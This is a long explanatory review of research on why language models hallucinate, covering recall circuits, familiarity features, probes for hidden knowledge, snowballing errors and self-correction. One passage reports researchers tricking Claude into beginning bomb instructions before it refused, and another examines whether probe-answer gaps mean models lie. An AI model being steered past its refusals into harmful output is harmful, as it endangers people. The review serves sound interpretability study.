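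The bound also explains errors only when the model lacks the relevant fact. Qwen2.5-3B could answer "Greek" for one wording but not for others, and Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. Some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses, but a model that retrieves a fact under one wording doesn't lack that fact in the theory's sense, even if it fails under another. Country capitals appear often in training data, so the bound doesn't explain why a model would get them wrong.

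### Errors copied from the corpus

Falsehoods in the training text cause a different kind of error. If 70% of the sentences naming Australia's capital had "Canberra" and 30% had "Sydney", the model with the lowest loss would give "Sydney" a 30% probability. More text with the same proportions would only make that estimate more precise. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans called such errors imitative falsehoods and built TruthfulQA to test for them.

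These errors behave differently from guesses about rare facts. Greedy decoding would remove the Sydney error, since "Canberra" is still the most probable answer. But if most of the text repeated the misconception, greedy decoding would produce it every time. The model would confidently repeat the same answer, so asking again wouldn't expose the error as it did with Kalai's birthday.

For several years, researchers mainly attributed hallucination to bad data. Kalai and Vempala accept that it contributes, but their result shows that cleaning the data wouldn't be enough. Kalai and colleagues don't analyse errors copied from training data mathematically, and they note that post-training already reduces some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

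### Is hallucination unavoidable for any computer?

A separate argument is meant to cover every possible model, whatever its training. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) bases it on diagonalisation, the method that Georg Cantor used to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, write out a simple version. List all the models and all the questions, then define the true answer to each question as the opposite of what the model with the same number answers:

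| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| "True" answer | no | no | yes |

Continuing this forever makes every model on the list wrong about at least one question. It is also possible to make each model wrong infinitely often, but Mohsin and colleagues' proof of this contains a slip. It assigns question k to model k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so each model comes up only once. An order that keeps returning to every model, such as 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on, repairs the proof.

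The proof's weakness is that it defines the correct answers to disagree with the models' answers, rather than taking them from facts about the world. It also doesn't show how often a model would meet such a question. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the practical example of asking a model to write a grammatical sentence that it can't write. Any sentence the model writes would be wrong, as would anything a person wrote in reply to the same request.

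Mohsin and colleagues base their second argument on a real problem, deciding whether a program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program and input. If a model made only finitely many mistakes on this problem, we could put the correct answers to those cases in a table and use the model for the rest. That would decide every case, which Turing showed to be impossible, so the model must make infinitely many mistakes.

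They argue that this matters in practice because users do ask whether a loop in their code will terminate. But the theorem is about all programs. Many ordinary loops are easy to judge, and the proof doesn't rule out a model that is right about every program anyone shows it. The proof also assumes that the model always answers "yes" or "no". A model that may abstain can decline the cases it can't settle and make no false claims.

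The computability argument and Kalai and colleagues' argument differ in what qualifies as a hallucination. In the diagonal proof, any output other than the designated answer is a hallucination, even "I don't know". If a hallucination has to be a plausible falsehood, the proof shows only that no model can answer everything correctly. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the impossibility result but argues that hallucinations can be made rare enough not to matter.

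Computability does not prevent a model from answering an ordinary question, such as when a person was born. A program could look up the answer in a finite table of the birthdays of everyone who has ever lived. Models get birthdays wrong because the date was missing from their training text, or because they failed to store or retrieve it.

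## Can a model's internal state tell a true answer from a plausible one?

When a language model names the wrong father for someone, it may have no information about that person, or it may have recalled someone who is connected to them but isn't their father. The reader sees a plausible name either way, but the model's hidden states may differ between the two cases. Several research groups have tried to use these states to detect wrong answers.

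### How a model recalls a fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two older base models, GPT-J and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". For each model, they used about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly. In this example, "Music" is the last token of the subject, and "by" is the last token of the prompt, where the model produces "Apple".

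Recall begins in the early layers, which collect information about the subject at its last token. Geva and colleagues applied the model's output matrix to the hidden state at that token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 were distinctive words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward steps reduced that share by about 88%, while switching off attention steps reduced it by less than 30%.

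Information about the relation "is owned by" then moves to the last token, where attention picks out the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state. Geva and colleagues found this order by blocking attention over several layers at a time. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers came earlier.

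In the final step, attention selects the right attribute, moving it to first place from an average rank of about 1,000th in the subject's hidden state. This happened in 68% of GPT-2's answers, so it is the usual route but not the only one. The first step may differ in newer models, since *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that facts in Qwen-based models are concentrated more in attention than in the feed-forward steps.

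### Wrong answers that use real associations

Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that the same process also produces some false ones. Text about Barack Obama often mentions Chicago, so a model may say he was born there instead of in Honolulu. They contrast this with "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago", which they treat as true. People evidently make this kind of mistake too, since Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and later taught in Chicago.

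Obama's birthplace is only an illustration. The experiment used 12,293 unfinished sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, which the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B had to complete. To sort the wrong answers, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

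JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

Here P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, and M is their average. The divergence is zero if nothing changes and can't exceed 1 bit. Suppose a model gives each of 100 first names a probability of 1% when the subject is blocked. If it gave one name 90% before blocking and split the remainder evenly among the others, the divergence is 0.72 bits. If it gave that name only 10%, the divergence is 0.03 bits.

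A wrong answer counted as an associated hallucination if its divergence was above the average for correct answers. Otherwise it was unassociated, meaning the model had relied little on the information it had stored about the subject.

| Type of answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Wrong, associated | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Wrong, unassociated | 7,381 | 7,655 |

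Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's wrong answers and 14% of Mistral's. These figures may be underestimates because the threshold is strict. Some correct answers must fall below the average for correct answers, so the unassociated group probably includes some errors that drew on real knowledge of the subject.

The test also detects any reliance on the subject, including on how a name looks. An Icelandic surname could make a model guess an Icelandic father even if it knew nothing about the family. This is probably rare, because obscure people have informative names too, and Llama seldom made associated errors about them. Its answers about the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views were 5% correct, 1% associated errors and 94% unassociated errors. For the people with the most page views, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%.

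Most of these errors therefore look like the guesses that Kalai and colleagues' theory describes. When the model had little information about someone, it spread its probability over many possible names, but in associated errors it concentrated its probability on a few answers, much as it did when it answered correctly.

### Can a detector find the associated errors?

Cheang and colleagues tested several common ways of detecting hallucinations. Three were probes, which read the subject's hidden state, the attention paid to the subject, or the hidden state at the last token. The other two used the probability of the answer and the subject's popularity. These are the AUROCs for separating each kind of error from correct answers in Llama:

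| What the detector used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Each probe trained on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of the kind it had to detect, so it had relevant examples to learn the difference from. Measuring agreement among five sampled answers to the same question didn't solve the problem either. This method had an AUROC of 0.84 for unassociated errors but only 0.62 for associated ones.

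Training the model to refuse ran into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 that it had answered correctly. It then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors. But it refused questions that had led to associated errors about as often as those it had previously answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). When the researchers trained the model to refuse associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

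### Is this result circular?

The labels may guarantee part of the result, because Cheang and colleagues classify an error as associated if attention to the subject strongly affects it, then report that attention to the subject matters in associated errors. They acknowledge the overlap and offer two other interventions as independent evidence. Corrupting the hidden states of the subject's tokens, or of the last token, had similar effects on correct answers and associated errors, but much weaker effects on unassociated errors.

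The intervention on the subject's tokens is not fully independent of the test that blocks attention. Information can reach the last token from the subject only through attention, so an answer that changes when attention is blocked will usually also change when the subject's hidden state is corrupted. The link with popularity is better evidence, because page views were not used to assign the labels. The lengths of the hidden states are also consistent with the distinction between associated and unassociated errors. In layers 10 to 15 of Llama, the subject's hidden states were about 5% shorter for unassociated errors than for correct answers, while those for associated errors were about as long as for correct answers.

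The divergence also depends on confidence, as the example with 100 names shows. Choosing errors with a high divergence tends to select the confident ones, so answer probabilities fail to detect them partly because of how the errors were labelled. This problem matters less for the probes, which could have used any information in the hidden states. If those states had contained a strong signal of truth separate from confidence, the probes should have detected it.

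The last-token probe's score of 0.69 is still above chance, and the signal might be stronger elsewhere in the model, since this probe read only the last layer. Cheang and colleagues' claim that hidden states mainly reflect recall is well supported for these questions and models. Supporting their stronger suggestion, that models have little awareness of whether they are being truthful, would require searching more layers and tokens.

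### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal of familiarity directly. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a hidden state as a sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active at once:

h ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼ dⱼ

Here dⱼ is a direction, or feature, aⱼ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. The researchers asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

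They then searched for features that were active for one group and inactive for the other across all four subjects. The best ones were in the middle layers. One feature in the smaller model responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", while another responded to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". Llama 3.1 8B had similar features.

Ferrando and colleagues steered the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B with these features. Adding the unknown feature made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar things, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Adding the known feature could make it invent details about "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so these results don't show how strongly the features affect an ordinary answer. But when the researchers changed the weights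 so that no layer could write to the unknown direction, refusals fell sharply, which suggests the model normally relies on it. Steering had smaller effects in the two larger models.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features controlled refusals in the assistant. Post-training therefore seems to have connected refusal to a familiarity signal that the model had already learned from next-token training.

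These features also affect recall. When the unknown feature was added, the attention heads that normally extract an attribute attended less to the subject, even when the model knew the subject well. This fits the weak flow of information that Cheang and colleagues saw in unassociated errors. Familiarity may also explain why made-up places disturbed models' answers more than places from fiction in Dies and colleagues' experiments, though they didn't examine these features.

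### How a familiar name can misfire

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained commercial model. A circuit that makes the model reply that it lacks the information is active by default. When a question names someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress that circuit and the model answers. For the unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin", the circuit stays active and the model declines to answer. When the researchers activated the known-entity features for the Batkin question, the model fairly consistently answered that he plays chess.

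This arrangement can fail because recognising a name is different from knowing the answer to a question about that person. A name may appear often enough in the training text to become familiar, while the text contains little else about the person. The known-entity features can then suppress the refusal, and the model answers anyway. Anthropic found that this happens naturally as well as under intervention. When the model was asked about the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, for example, several known-entity features were active, though less so than for Michael Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough produced a refusal.

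Associated errors should pass such a check easily, because they mostly concern well-known people. Familiarity would correctly indicate that the model knows a lot about Obama, but that wouldn't help decide between Chicago and Honolulu. Nobody seems to have tested known-entity features on Cheang and colleagues' two kinds of error, so this is an inference from separate experiments.

A signal about the particular answer would be more useful. Ferrando and colleagues found a second kind of feature that partly provides one. In the assistant version of an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma, one feature was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about undisclosed information, such as the unknown cause of a fire. The test excluded refusals, so the feature detected some errors on questions the model hadn't refused. But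 the test didn't separate errors about familiar subjects from the rest, so the score could come mostly from the easier cases.

Researchers can also use internal states to detect when a model guessed an answer but its output described a calculation. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When Claude's output described calculating the cosine of a large number, they found no sign of any calculation. These findings are useful evidence of how the model reached an answer, but they don't settle whether the answer is correct. The evidence is also incomplete, because the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

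Once an answer has begun, fluency may make an error harder to stop. Anthropic's researchers tricked Claude into starting to give instructions for a bomb, and features that promote grammar and consistency pushed it to finish the sentence. It refused only in the next sentence. If factual answers work the same way, a mistaken signal of familiarity could lead the model to complete a false sentence before any later signal of uncertainty takes effect. The experiment involved a harmful request, though, and didn't test factual answers.

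### When a true conclusion looks like a valid argument

Models can also apply an internal signal for truth to the wrong question. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) asked models whether the conclusions of 1,280 short arguments followed from their premises. They call a conclusion "plausible" if it is true in the real world, which is stricter than the usual sense of sounding right.

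One valid argument with a false conclusion was "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Some dogs are cats." One invalid argument with a true conclusion was "No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. Some dogs are canines." A model that judged only the logic would do equally well whether the conclusion was true or false, but Qwen2.5-32B did not:

| Argument | Conclusion | Accuracy, answering directly | Accuracy, after written reasoning |
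|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% | 98.7% |
| Valid | False | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | True | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid | False | 98.0% | 100% |

The researchers measured the bias by averaging two gaps. For direct answers, the gap was 39.1 points for valid arguments and 30.5 for invalid ones, so the bias was 34.8 points. Written reasoning reduced the bias to about 10 points.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then compared the model's internal directions for the two judgments. The validity direction was the difference between the model's mean internal states for arguments it labelled valid and for those it labelled invalid. The other direction was computed the same way from separate sentences the model labelled true or false. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.48 to 0.64. The validity direction's cosine similarity to directions for two unrelated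 judgments, including whether a request was harmless, was between −0.17 and 0.13.

In some late layers, adding or subtracting the truth direction often reversed the model's judgment of validity, and doing the same with the validity direction could reverse its judgment of truth. Across ten post-trained models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the bias tended to be larger where the truth and validity directions were more similar.

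This is good evidence that the two judgments interact inside the models, but part of the overlap may come from the words used to answer. The researchers took the hidden states just before the model wrote its label, and "valid" is closer in meaning to "true" than to "harmless". A direction that makes the model more likely to write "true" might also make it more likely to write "valid", even if the model assessed logic and fact separately in earlier layers. The link with the size of the bias is harder to explain this way.

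The overlap also doesn't determine the model's answers, since written reasoning greatly reduced the bias without making the directions significantly less similar. Bertolazzi and colleagues got a comparable reduction by adding the average difference between the hidden states for the two tasks. This removed most of Qwen2.5-32B's preference for true conclusions, cutting its bias to 7.2 points, but its accuracy on the logic task rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%.

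They suggest the confusion comes from the training text, where valid arguments usually have true premises and therefore true conclusions. If validity and truth rarely occur separately in that text, training does little to make a model represent them separately. They didn't test this explanation.

### How far do familiarity, plausibility and truth separate?

Familiarity is quite clearly distinct from truth, but a signal of familiarity alone could still be useful. In Cheang and colleagues' data, a detector that caught every unassociated error would remove 7,381 of Llama's 8,787 wrong answers. But 1,406 of the 4,912 answers left, or 29%, would still be wrong, with about the same confidence as the correct answers.

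Probes can also separate truth from plausibility in the sense of likely wording. Marks and Tegmark's probes, for example, worked on negated statements where the more probable ending was false. This is consistent with the poor detection of associated errors because the probes had different tasks. Marks and Tegmark applied theirs to finished statements about simple facts, which could be checked against what the model had memorised. Cheang and colleagues used their last-token probe to predict whether an answer would be correct before the model gave it.

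A model that has memorised Obama's birthplace might therefore recognise "Obama was born in Chicago" as false once the sentence is complete, even if the association with Chicago led it to write that sentence. A model that never learned his birthplace has only indirect clues to check the sentence against. Cheang and colleagues class both mistakes as associated hallucinations, but a better probe could reliably catch only the first. How many of these hallucinations it could catch depends on how often a model gives a wrong answer when it has the correct one available.

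## Why can the right answer be readable inside a model and still not be said?

One sign that a model can have the right answer available and still give a wrong one is that probes often judge facts slightly more accurately than the model's own answers do. Some researchers took this to mean that models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested that interpretation on two older base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared a linear probe with the answer that the model itself found more probable. These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

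| Questions | Model's own answer | Probe | Weighted average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (general yes-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The largest gap is on CREAK, where GPT-J's own answers were no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues think a better prompt could have changed this. CREAK was also the only set with many cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, as the lying interpretation would require. In most other disagreements, either the probe or the model was unsure, and much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration. The comparison also favours the probe because it learned from labelled examples and the model saw none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, it answered more accurately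 than the probe on SciQ and CREAK.

These were all choices between two answers, and a model can have information that counts against one answer without having stored the right one. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a stricter measure. For each question, it collected many candidate answers and calculated K, the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one scores higher. K is much like an AUROC for a single question.

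The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe. If the probe gives a higher K than any score based on the output, Gekhman and colleagues say that the model has hidden knowledge. One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B confused the two:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe score |
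|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The output probabilities ordered three of these pairs correctly, so K is 3/8, while the probe ordered all eight correctly. But every probe score is below 0.5, so the probe would have rejected all six answers at the usual cut-off.

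Gekhman and colleagues tested three post-trained models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers per question. The probe's K exceeded that of the best output-based score by 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. The best output-based score was the probability that the model, when shown an answer, would label it "True". Llama did fairly well on this score. Much of what it failed to recall was therefore not really hidden, because it could recognise the answer when asked.

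For 7.2% of questions, the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one. The probe can't have done this by preferring likely answers, because the model was extremely unlikely to give these ones. But the form of the answers may have helped it somewhat, because the right ones came from a database of real names, while the wrong ones were the model's own inventions and mistakes.

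A similar gap appears in stories. De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, used 25 pairs of short stories that differed in one passage. In one version Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years, and in the other she doesn't care about her diet. In both, she later orders a cheeseburger. Probes at the end of the cheeseburger sentence distinguished the contradictory stories from the coherent ones with 80% to 96% accuracy across six models. The models' own coherence judgments did so with only 52% to 77% accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B rated the coherent stories 6.63 out of 7 on average and the contradictory ones 6.61.

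De Langis and colleagues gave the probes an unfair advantage by choosing which sentence to apply them to. At the last word of the story, the probes' accuracy fell to between 60% and 82%. The information may have faded, or it may have stayed at the earlier sentence, where attention could still have retrieved it. When the researchers added a passage explaining that a friend had confused Mary with someone else, probes could barely distinguish the explained stories from the contradictory ones (41% to 64%). The original probes may therefore have detected mostly that the cheeseburger was unexpected. If so, the models hadn't represented the contradiction that they failed to report.

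### Reading a token and writing it

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, make two measurements at the first token of an answer, which lets them avoid the question of what a model knows. *Read* records whether the right token can be decoded from the middle layers. *Write* records whether that token gets the highest score at the output when tokens such as punctuation are excluded.

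Eight Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, both base and post-trained, correctly answered only 14% to 28% of 500 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions. The right token counted as readable if it scored higher than every decoy. Each question had up to eight decoys, which were the first tokens of other answers to the same type of question. For a question about a birthplace, the decoys would come from the names of other places, so a method that detected only that the answer should be a place would fail.

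| Method of reading the middle layers | Failures where the right token was readable |
|---|---|
| The model's output matrix | 23–42% |
| The output matrix, with a correction fitted to each layer | 33–43% |
| A trained probe | 27–31% |
| A probe trained on randomly assigned answers | 10–15% |

The random control succeeded about 11% of the time, as expected from picking one of nine tokens at random. The trained probe beat that control by 14 to 21 percentage points in every model, so chance does not explain its success. But the three working methods often disagreed about which failures were readable, and all three agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures. Each method missed the right token in most failures, as we would expect if the models had never learned many of these facts. Results were similar in five Qwen3 base models with up to 14 billion parameters.

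These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The earlier version normalised the final hidden state twice, which distorted every measurement at the output. For Qwen2.5 3B, the distorted state reproduced the model's top token only 16% of the time. Ruscio and Thompson withdrew their claim that some model families fail for a different reason from others. They still treat several subgroup results for the original eight models as provisional, because their code matched records by the text of the question.

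### The selection margin

Whether the model writes the right token depends on the selection margin:

M = z(right token) − z(strongest wrong token)

Here z is the output logit. If M is negative, greedy decoding picks a wrong token, even if a probe could easily read the right one from the middle layers.

Ruscio and Thompson split each logit into two parts. They averaged the final hidden states over all 500 questions. A token's baseline is the logit it would get from this average state, and the rest of its logit is specific to the question. The margin splits in the same way:

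M = (baseline of right − baseline of wrong) + (specific part of right − specific part of wrong)

Suppose the question is where someone was born, the right answer is Leeds, and each city is one token. With invented logits:

| Token | Baseline | Specific to this question | Total logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 8.0 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Manchester | 7.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Leeds | 5.5 | 4.0 | 9.5 |

The margin for Leeds is 9.5 − 10.5 = −1.0, made up of −2.5 from the baseline and +1.5 from the question. The evidence specific to this person favours Leeds, but the model writes "London" because London's baseline lead is larger than the 1.5 the question adds for Leeds.

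The frequency of common words appears to explain few of the cases in which models name the wrong city. In the eight models, a token's baseline correlated with the logarithm of its frequency in ordinary text (0.50 to 0.57), and the baseline favoured the wrong token in 67% to 82% of failures. But when Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction associated with frequency from the final hidden state, the right token came first in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% when they removed a random component of the same size. In the Qwen3 models, removing the frequency direction did no better than the random change.

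The 67% to 82% figure overstates the role of frequency because the wrong token is chosen for having the highest total logit, which includes the baseline. The chosen tokens would therefore tend to have high baselines even if frequency had decided very few of the errors. The head start is also often too small to matter. In Mistral 7B, removing the frequency direction improved the margin by 0.29 logits more than a random change did, which would still leave Leeds 0.7 logits behind in the example.

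More often, the right answer has too little support. When Ruscio and Thompson raised the right token's support to its median level in the model's successful answers, that token came first in 83% to 92% of failures. Lowering the wrong token to the typical level of losing tokens in successful answers did so in only 3% to 8%. The example shows why this could happen, since taking 1.5 off London's logit only puts Manchester first, while adding 1.5 to Leeds's logit puts Leeds above both.

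Because the edit gives the right answer a typical winning score, its frequent success is unsurprising. The edit also requires knowing the right answer, and it works whether or not that answer was readable beforehand. In pairs of failures with similar margins, the edit repaired the one with a readable right answer less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points. A high repair rate is therefore not evidence that the model had the fact. It does suggest that in most failures, a right answer with typical support would have beaten the wrong one. This was less true of very small models, since the same edit repaired only 47% of failures in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, compared with 85% in the 14-billion one.

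### What a better phrasing supplies

Another version of the same question can supply the missing support. Ruscio and Thompson looked for facts that a model got right in one prompt format and wrong in another, such as "Question: … Answer:" and "Q: … A:". They found 18 to 45 such pairs in each of the eight models. They then copied the hidden state from three quarters of the way through the layers in the successful run into the same point in the failing run, and ran the remaining layers.

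The right token then ranked first in 56% to 89% of the failing prompts. A hidden state from a successful prompt about a different fact worked in at most 12%, so the transfer did more than generally improve the model's ability to answer questions. When Ruscio and Thompson copied only the outputs of the late feed-forward steps, the right token ranked first in 50% to 90% of cases. Late attention had a clear effect in only two of the eight models.

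The successful state may already have contained the answer, so the transfer may simply have copied it over. Even so, the result is fairly good evidence that, by the last quarter of the layers, only one of the two formats had given the right answer enough support. This fits Faghih and colleagues' suggestion that equivalent questions trigger different retrieval paths to the same fact, though these tests changed only the format and the instruction, not the wording of the question.

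Getting the first token right is often not enough. When Ruscio and Thompson raised the right token's support during generation, the models began with that token in 83% to 93% of failures but gave a correct full answer in only 31% to 38%. Some first tokens fit several names, so a model pushed into writing "John" when the answer is "John Steinbeck" can still continue with "Updike". Each later token also comes from a new hidden state that was not edited.

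### How one wrong word leads to another

A wrong first token can harm an answer more than a right one helps it, because the rest of the answer has to fit what came first. If an answer wrongly begins with "Yes", the most fluent continuation is usually a reason for "yes".

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested the versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 available at the time on 1,500 yes-no questions that are hard to answer in one step. Each question was about whether a number is prime, whether a US senator fits two conditions, or whether a series of flights connects two cities. The models began with "Yes" or "No" at least 95% of the time. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 17% correctly, and they gave a justification for every wrong answer.

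GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and added that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. In a separate session, it answered correctly that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. When Zhang and colleagues checked all the false justifications this way, GPT-4 labelled 87% of its own as wrong, and ChatGPT labelled 67% of its own as wrong. They call such errors snowballed hallucinations because they keep the model's output consistent with an earlier mistake.

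The separate check was often much easier than the original question, since testing one factor takes less work than testing whether a number is prime. A bias towards answering "No" could also explain the results for primes, because "No" was both the wrong answer to the first question and the right answer to the check. It couldn't explain the results for senators and flights, where the wrong first answer was "Yes" and the right answer to the check was "No".

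When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the models answered all the senator questions correctly and made far fewer errors on the other two sets. This is good evidence that answering too early caused many of the mistakes. However, an error in the reasoning could still lead to another. In one case, ChatGPT stated that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, then invented a third to match. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference.

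### What models write when they run out of facts

A numbered list creates a similar pressure, because the fluent continuation after "6." is a sixth item. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) used such lists to study what they call fallback behaviours, meaning what a model writes when it has no more facts to give. They asked for 25 answers to questions with at most 15 correct ones, such as the colours of the Olympic rings, and labelled each answer correct, invented or repeated.

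Pythia-12B almost always gave correct answers first, then made some up, and finally repeated itself. Part of this order is unavoidable, since a model that has run out of correct answers can only make them up or repeat itself. It could repeat itself before making answers up, but Ivgi and colleagues found the same general order in every model and dataset they tested, including Llama 3 models.

The same progression appeared across models of different strength. Small or briefly trained models mostly repeated themselves, while stronger ones gave more correct answers and more invented ones. For lists about people who don't exist, the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. None of the Pythia models declined to answer. Better language models therefore made errors that were harder to spot, at least in this family.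 When the prompt didn't request 25 answers, the larger Pythia models still repeated fewer items on average than the smaller ones (9.7 compared with 16.4) and invented more (6.2 compared with 2.9).

Sampling at a higher temperature made Pythia-12B repeat itself less, but it also made the model invent more and lose some correct answers. If the right token has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always chooses it, while sampling at a temperature of 1 chooses a different token 49% of the time.

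Ivgi and colleagues then showed base models an alternative to inventing answers. They gave them three example lists, each of which ended when the facts ran out and was followed by another topic. Llama 2 and Llama 3 often copied this and stopped early, but Pythia and OLMo hardly changed. So whether a model invents an answer depends partly on whether stopping is also a plausible continuation.

### Do reasoning models correct themselves?

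Reasoning models write a long chain of steps before they answer, so they don't have to commit to "Yes" or "No" in the first word. They can also reject an earlier step, even though they can't delete it. Researchers test this ability by inserting an error into the chain and making the model continue from there.

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), all the models tested, with 7 to 671 billion parameters, corrected some of the errors inserted into their reasoning. Even models not advertised as trained to correct themselves did so, and one wrote "Wait a minute, let me double-check that". But the errors still made every model except DeepSeek-R1 noticeably less accurate. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B recovered about as well as QwQ 32B Preview, a smaller model trained to reason, so the ability to correct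 errors doesn't seem to come only from training on reasoning.

A right final answer is also weaker evidence of self-correction than it seems. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes a model that corrects an error inserted into its written steps from one that silently bypasses the error and reaches the right answer. In a silent bypass, the answer did not depend on the written steps, so the model did not need to correct the error.

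The inserted errors may also be unusually easy to detect. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, uses arithmetic slips such as 3 + 4 = 6, which a capable model would rarely make itself. A model is more likely to miss its own mistakes. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) studies unedited reasoning. It sorted chains by whether the first step already pointed to the right answer, and found that this strongly predicted whether the final answer was right. It concludes that the self-correction of reasoning models "appears to be overstated". This is a correlation, and a difficult question could cause both a bad first step and a wrong final answer, although the study excluded questions that a model got right every time or wrong every time.

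These tests mostly use mathematics, where a model can check a step by redoing it. It can't work out a birthplace that way. Trying to recall the fact again may help if the first attempt failed because of the phrasing, but not if the model never learned it. Reasoning also didn't reliably help with the stories about Mary. Of the two reasoning models that de Langis and colleagues tested, one judged coherence at roughly chance level, and the other sometimes mistook harmless details for contradictions, such as a man exercising before and after his walks.

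### Repairs made while the model runs

If a wrong answer usually wins because the right one lacks support, a repair that makes the same change for every question should have limited success. Inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, steers a model along directions associated with truthful answers. Suppose we added a fixed vector d to the final hidden state instead. The margin would change by

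d · (w_right − w_wrong)

where w is the row of the output matrix for each token. This amount depends only on which two tokens are competing. A vector that helped Leeds beat London for someone born in Leeds would do exactly the same for someone born in London. Inference-time intervention acts on earlier activations, so later layers can respond differently to each question, and it may therefore do better than this. Still, steering did little for factual recall in Ying and colleagues' experiments.

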